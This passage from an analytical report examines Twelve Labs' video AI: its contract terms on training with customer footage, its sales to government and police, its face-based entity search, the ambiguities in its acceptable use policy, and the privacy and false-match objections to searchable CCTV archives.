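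The company has publicly described the quantity of its data more clearly than its origin. Intel Capital said the company had collected "hundreds of millions" of video-text datasets, presumably meaning individual items. The training section of the *Pegasus-1 Technical Report* does not identify the source of its annotated videos. Licensing would not remove the risk of bias, since a television station could license its entire archive of crime reports.

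Lee's statement about customer data is easier to check against the company's contracts. Twelve Labs' *Terms of Use* (January 2024) were probably still in force when he spoke. They let the company use customers' videos to "improve and enhance" its services. They gave it broader rights to use output, meaning the captions, search matches and embeddings that the software produced from those videos, to "run, operate, train, improve and enhance" its products. The sections granting these rights offered no opt-out.

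The next known version, Twelve Labs' *이용약관* (2025), made the permission explicit. Since 16 May 2025, these terms of use for customers who sign up online have allowed the company to train on customer data, including uploaded material and output, "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". The company still displayed these terms in November 2026.

Customers with an enterprise contract get better protection. Under the AI clauses, Twelve Labs may not use their inputs or outputs to train or improve its AI "except solely for the benefit of Customer". The company could therefore use a film studio's footage to train a custom model for that studio, but not to improve the general version of Marengo. Twelve Labs' *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2025), effective from 9 July, make this slightly less clear by adding the word "improve" to a standard template that limits the use of customer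 data to providing and maintaining the service. The most natural reading is that the more specific ban on training limits that addition. These terms replaced an earlier version, so enterprise customers may have had different protection in December 2024.

Lee's statement is consistent with the contracts if Twelve Labs had permission to train on customers' material in 2024 but chose not to. Companies often write broader permissions than they need. He may also have been thinking only of enterprise customers, or only of the original footage and not the captions and embeddings derived from it. This last reading is strained, because a caption of a customer's video is still information from that customer. If the company had already trained its models on captions or embeddings, most customers would reasonably consider the statement false. The contracts do not show whether it did so.

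Lee's assurance is not reliable evidence of what Twelve Labs has done since May 2025. It may have been true when he gave it and become outdated when the company later changed its practice, or the company may never have used the new permission. But the company offers a setting for opting out of training, which suggests that it at least intended to train on data from customers who did not opt out. It could clear this up by stating whether it used any customer footage to train Marengo 3.5 or Pegasus 1.6.

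Also, only the account holder can opt out. A shopper or passer-by in a customer's footage has no account and probably doesn't know that Twelve Labs has the recording. In its 2023 privacy policy, the company relied on customers to obtain any legally required consent.

### "Video superintelligence" and wider risks

TwelveLabs announced its Series B in July 2026 as funding to build "Video Superintelligence". The release does not define the term, but it describes a system that stores, searches and reasons about footage. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, which is much broader, so the phrase is probably best read as marketing.

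The announcement does not mention a risk assessment or a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond. Even for a narrow system, an assessment could cover false descriptions, bias and the misidentification of people. These problems matter more as the company moves beyond media customers, and in the same release it promotes its work with governments on "mission-critical workflows".

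Lee did not discuss AI regulation or the danger of losing control of advanced AI in his statement for the release or in the parts of the 2024 interview that Wiggers published. His closest remark was that Twelve Labs was working to create AI that "respects people's civil liberties".

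## Government and police use: what the company sells and what it forbids

Lee named city governments as partners and made his promise about civil liberties in the same interview. The promise matters most with government customers, because governments film people who never agreed to it and can act on what they find.

Twelve Labs' *Video AI for Government*, a sales page, offers search in ordinary language across CCTV, drones, body-worn cameras and footage sent in by citizens. An analyst can ask for every appearance of a person, vehicle or behaviour without going through each feed. The software can also reconstruct an incident from several cameras and search months of archived footage for recurring behaviour and anomalies. Customers can run it on their own machines, including air-gapped ones, which have no connection to any outside network. *Video AI for Security* makes a similar offer to security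 teams under the heading "Behavioral Surveillance", and covers live feeds as well as recordings.

Twelve Labs goes further in its pitch to US defence and intelligence buyers. In his March 2026 article, Mascari listed "persistent surveillance" as a suitable workload, meaning that software watches many feeds and flags activity of interest so people don't have to monitor them constantly. He also listed pattern-of-life analysis, which means following people or vehicles over time to learn their routines and notice departures from them.

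### How entity search finds a person

Entity search is the feature that looks for a particular person. Twelve Labs' *Entity search* guide, which labels the feature a beta, sets out the steps:

1. The customer creates a collection, a group of related people. The guide's security examples include a building's employees and its visitors.
2. The customer uploads reference photographs. Twelve Labs asks for clear images of each person's face, and recommends a variety of outfits, lighting and angles.
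3. The customer creates an "entity" by giving the person a name and attaching the photographs.
4. The customer searches for that entity, adding an action if they like, such as "is walking".
5. Marengo returns a ranked list of clips with their start and end times.

The no-code version of Twelve Labs' *Entity search* reduces the search to typing @ and the person's name.

The feature therefore almost certainly uses faces, though Twelve Labs does not explain the matching and the software may also use build, hair or clothing. The customer must already have pictures of the person, so the feature is narrower than a system that can identify any stranger. A police force with a store of custody photographs could easily meet that requirement. The guide lists investigating incidents and finding missing persons as uses for surveillance footage.

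### Sejong City and other customers

The government page names only one government customer, Sejong, the South Korean city that houses many national ministries. The evidence is one undated quotation from the city's unnamed "CTO", who calls Sejong a "design partner" and the first city in the world to deploy this kind of technology. A design partner is an early customer that helps shape a product, often at a low price or free. The quotation is decent evidence of a trial or an early deployment, but when it began, how many cameras it covered, what the system was used for and what resulted do not seem to be public.

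UCLG ASPAC, a regional association of local governments, counts 3,751 cameras in Sejong. A control centre monitors them day and night and can pass footage to the police or fire department. Jeong, in *Sejong City "Analyzing CCTV with Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a 2022 demonstration of software that identified people and vehicles and worked out their routes by comparing footage from several cameras. Neither source mentions Twelve Labs, so neither is grounds for attributing that system to the company.

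In July 2025, Twelve Labs signed a memorandum of understanding with LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company. Asia Economy's *Twelve Labs Signs MOU with LG CNS for Advanced Video AI* lists public safety among the target industries. VentureSquare's *트웰브랩스, LG CNS와 MOU 체결* adds investigative agencies and describes planned products that would detect events on CCTV, summarise body-camera and dashcam footage, and search for scenes related to a case. Such memorandums usually state intentions, and there is no public sign that this one has led to a police customer.

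Even less is known about the company's sales to the US government. *How TwelveLabs Built Video AI Infrastructure by Rejecting Every Shortcut* counts federal agencies among the company's customers but names none. In an undated job advertisement for a head of public sector sales, Twelve Labs listed the intelligence community, the Department of Defense and federal law enforcement as markets. Applicants needed an active or recent Top Secret clearance. The person hired would build the business "from the ground up", which suggests federal sales were small at the time.

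### What Lee has said about this work

Lee told Wiggers in December 2024 that the company had worked with municipalities, which he did not name, on "real-time threat detection", faster emergency response and traffic management. He hoped to expand into security within a few years. When Wiggers raised defence work, Lee would not confirm it outright. He linked In-Q-Tel's investment to national security and said the company was open to work that fitted its "ethical guidelines".

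It is unclear which guidelines he meant. The closest published document is the company's acceptable use policy. Its earliest known version, Twelve Labs' *Acceptable Use and Conduct Policy* (2025), took effect four months after the interview. The company may have had internal rules before then.

Lee was more direct in the podcast interview, which probably took place between September 2025 and June 2026. The article based on it is undated, but it mentions seven weeks of sales through Amazon's Bedrock, which began offering the models in July 2025. It also gives the company's total funding as $107.1 million, which places it before the Series B of July 2026.

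In it, Lee said that a company selling to federal agencies has to believe its technology is "dual use", meaning that it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses, and that its sales, engineering and research staff must all be "fully bought in". He warned that firms attracted only by the size of the federal market would fail. He also said "we need to like serve our nation and be patriotic" while describing the company's culture, comparing each day to a battle and colleagues to "foxhole buddies". It would be unfair to read that remark as a policy on which missions the company accepts. It is unclear which nation he meant, since the founders served in South Korea's military and the agencies are American.

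Lee also said the company wants to become "the universal video intelligence layer for all videos in the world", and he expected 40 or 50 billion devices with cameras within about three years. Taken literally, that ambition includes nearly every surveillance camera. The published article contains nothing from him about limits on government use, so the company's written rules are the best guide to those limits.

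### The acceptable use policy

The current policy of Twelve Labs took effect on 6 May 2025. These are the rules that matter most for surveillance:

| Use | Rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people by face, body or behaviour | Banned | Where the documentation permits it and the customer has the legal right |
| Inferring race, gender or specific age | Banned | The same |
| Predictive profiling that leads to unfair or harmful treatment | Banned | None |
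| Spyware, communications surveillance and "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" | Banned | None |
| High-risk uses that could cause death or serious injury | Banned | None |
| Decisions with serious consequences for a person | Banned without appropriate human oversight | None |
| Official law enforcement | Banned | Back-office work, and finding missing persons |
| Practices prohibited by Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Banned | None, whatever the rest of the policy allows |

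The list is fairly strict as written. The rule on race would bar a guard from searching for "Asian woman in a red coat", unless the documentation permits such searches. But "unauthorized" is not defined, so a government could argue that any monitoring its own law allows is authorised.

The policy's exception for faces is wide. The enterprise contract defines "Documentation" as the company's standard usage documentation, which would include the entity search guide. That guide explains how to find a person from photographs of their face. The policy therefore generally bans identifying people by their faces but allows it in the company's own product if the customer has the legal right. Twelve Labs can also change what the policy permits by editing the documentation.

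Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans several practices that involve video. The main one is live identification of people in public places by their faces or other biometric features for law enforcement, with exceptions for missing persons, imminent threats to life and suspects in serious crimes. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping CCTV or the internet, sorting people by biometric data to infer their race or religion, and most emotion recognition at work or school. Searching recorded footage for a suspect is not in itself prohibited, and Twelve Labs' software handles mostly recorded footage.

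The law enforcement clause is badly drafted. After the two exceptions, it adds "in each case ((i) and (ii)) unless permitted by the Documentation", along with a requirement that the customer have the legal right. Taken literally, this would let the police search for missing people only if the documentation did not allow it.

The drafters may have meant "only if", which would let police do back-office work and look for missing persons only where the documentation also permits it. But in the clauses on faces and race, the same phrase lifts the ban. If it does so here, police may do anything the documentation permits. That could include searching for a suspect, since the guide lists investigating incidents as a use.

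The narrow reading fits the text better, because "in each case" ties the condition to the two exceptions and not to the ban. But California law governs the company's standard contracts, and courts there can resolve a remaining ambiguity against the party that drafted the text, so a police customer could argue for the other reading.

### Four cases

If city employees run a control room where the software only flags fights, without identifying anyone, most of the policy is no obstacle. The ban on high-risk uses is harder to get around, because a missed fight could end in serious injury and because Twelve Labs' enterprise terms, in force since 22 April 2026, name "emergency services" as a forbidden high-risk activity. A city could reasonably reply that its staff still watch the screens and the software only adds alerts, but this becomes less convincing as staff come to rely on the alerts. If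 the room routinely sends clips to the police, the law enforcement ban may apply too. Yet threat detection and emergency response were the first examples Lee gave of the company's work with cities.

On the narrow reading, the policy forbids police from searching body-camera footage for a suspect, because this is neither back-office work nor a search for a missing person. On the wide reading, they can do it if they have the legal right. Twelve Labs' government page advertises something very close to this, with "evidence search" across body-worn footage and summaries that "an attorney can defend". A city's lawyers or a transport agency whose inspectors wear cameras could also want these features, but police forces are the obvious buyers.

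**Searching for a missing child** is the clearest permitted use, as long as the search does not impair anyone's civil liberties, and it meets a real need. Smart Cities World's *Seoul uses AI to speed up missing persons search* describes a system that can search up to 123,000 cameras at once for missing children and people with Alzheimer's disease, though the article does not mention Twelve Labs. However, Twelve Labs' enterprise terms forbid customers to submit the special categories of data in EU privacy law, which include biometric data used to identify a person. Read strictly, that could rule out the photographs that entity search depends on. The company probably does not intend this, and more likely adopted a standard template without adapting it to its own product.

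Whether the policy allows a military to use drone footage to learn someone's routine depends on the purpose. The law enforcement clause does not cover armed forces or intelligence agencies, and no other clause mentions them. The policy forbids using the routine to help plan a raid or an air strike, because that could plainly result in death. The ban on predictive profiling may also apply. The policy probably allows guards to study the traffic around their own base to spot unusual visits. Mascari's article recommends pattern-of-life analysis without distinguishing between these purposes.

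### Whether the sales material and the policy fit together

Twelve Labs could sell to federal law enforcement within its own rules, for example by helping to find trafficking victims or train staff. A military customer could also use the software for many things that endanger nobody. But searching body-camera evidence is hard to reconcile with the rules, as are the products for investigators that Twelve Labs and LG CNS announced eight weeks after the current policy took effect.

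Separate contracts could explain the rest. Twelve Labs' public terms forbid customers to upload "covered defense information" and other controlled government data, so a defence agency would normally need its own agreement. The standard enterprise terms do not exempt such an agency from the policy, and a clause on government rights treats the software as an ordinary commercial product, which federal agencies use on the same terms as anyone else. However, an amendment signed by both sides overrides the rest of the contract, so Twelve Labs could waive the ban on police work or high-risk uses for a single customer without the public knowing.

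No public evidence shows that it has done so. Alternatively, the sales staff may have written their pages without consulting the lawyers, or the company may rely on the wide reading of the police clause. Whichever explanation is right, the published policy is a poor guide to what government customers may do. Twelve Labs could fix much of this by rewriting the police clause and stating whether any customer has an exemption.

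Enforcement is also a problem on air-gapped networks, where Twelve Labs has no ordinary way of seeing what customers search for, though it reserves the right to investigate suspected violations and suspend access. Its *Supplemental Terms* (2026) do require metering software on such networks, and a licence stops working if the link to that software is broken for more than seven days. The stated purpose of the metering is to manage use of another supplier's licensed software, including the type and number of processors it runs on. The terms do not provide for checks on whom an agency is looking for.

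### The company's case and the objections

Twelve Labs has a good case for selling to governments. Governments already collect far more video than people can watch, and an investigator who finds the right clip in minutes may solve a crime or clear an innocent person. On its government page, the company promises audit trails "at every step", and Mascari argued that a useful answer must show where in the footage an event occurred and what evidence supports it. A person can then check the clip instead of trusting a summary. In the AI clauses of its enterprise contract, *Bonterms AI 표준 조항 (v1.0)*, Twelve Labs also tells customers to review all outputs independently. Customers can also keep footage on their own machines, which keeps it away from Twelve Labs and makes some leaks less likely.

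These safeguards mainly protect the customer. An audit trail helps people on the street only if someone outside the agency can inspect it, and keeping data inside an agency doesn't protect them from that agency. The main worry about surveillance is what the people holding the data do with it. Twelve Labs says on its government page that customers meet their compliance requirements "by architecture, not by policy", but the architecture controls where the data goes, not how those people use it.

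TechNode Global, a technology news site, lists the common objections to automated street surveillance, including loss of privacy, false positives, biased results and the risk that officials will target protesters or particular groups. It also warns that stored footage of identifiable people attracts hackers.

Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a large archive. Suppose each of Sejong's 3,751 cameras recorded 1,000 passers-by a day, and a search for one suspect wrongly matched one passer-by in 10,000. A single day's footage would produce about 375 false matches. If the suspect appeared ten times, fewer than 3% of the matches would be correct. These rates are invented, since Twelve Labs has not published an error rate for entity search, and good ranking would put many of the true matches near the top. But if the suspect was not in the city that day, every match would be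 an innocent person. Human review helps, although a reviewer may be too ready to see a likeness in a clip the software has already selected.

The objection to searchable archives would apply even if the software made no errors. Most people on CCTV have kept some privacy because nobody had the time to watch the recordings. An index removes that protection for everyone on camera, including people no one suspects of anything. To find a missing child quickly, a city has to make the footage of all its residents searchable, and someone can then use the same index to find a protester or an official's former wife. The index can't be designed to serve only good causes, so only rules about who may search, and for what, can separate these uses.

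The index can also become more powerful after a city has approved it. On its security page, Twelve Labs promises customers that they can "Query forever" and that new models will apply to footage they have already stored. A council that approved simple searches for lost children could later find that the same recordings support much more detailed tracking, which it never voted on.
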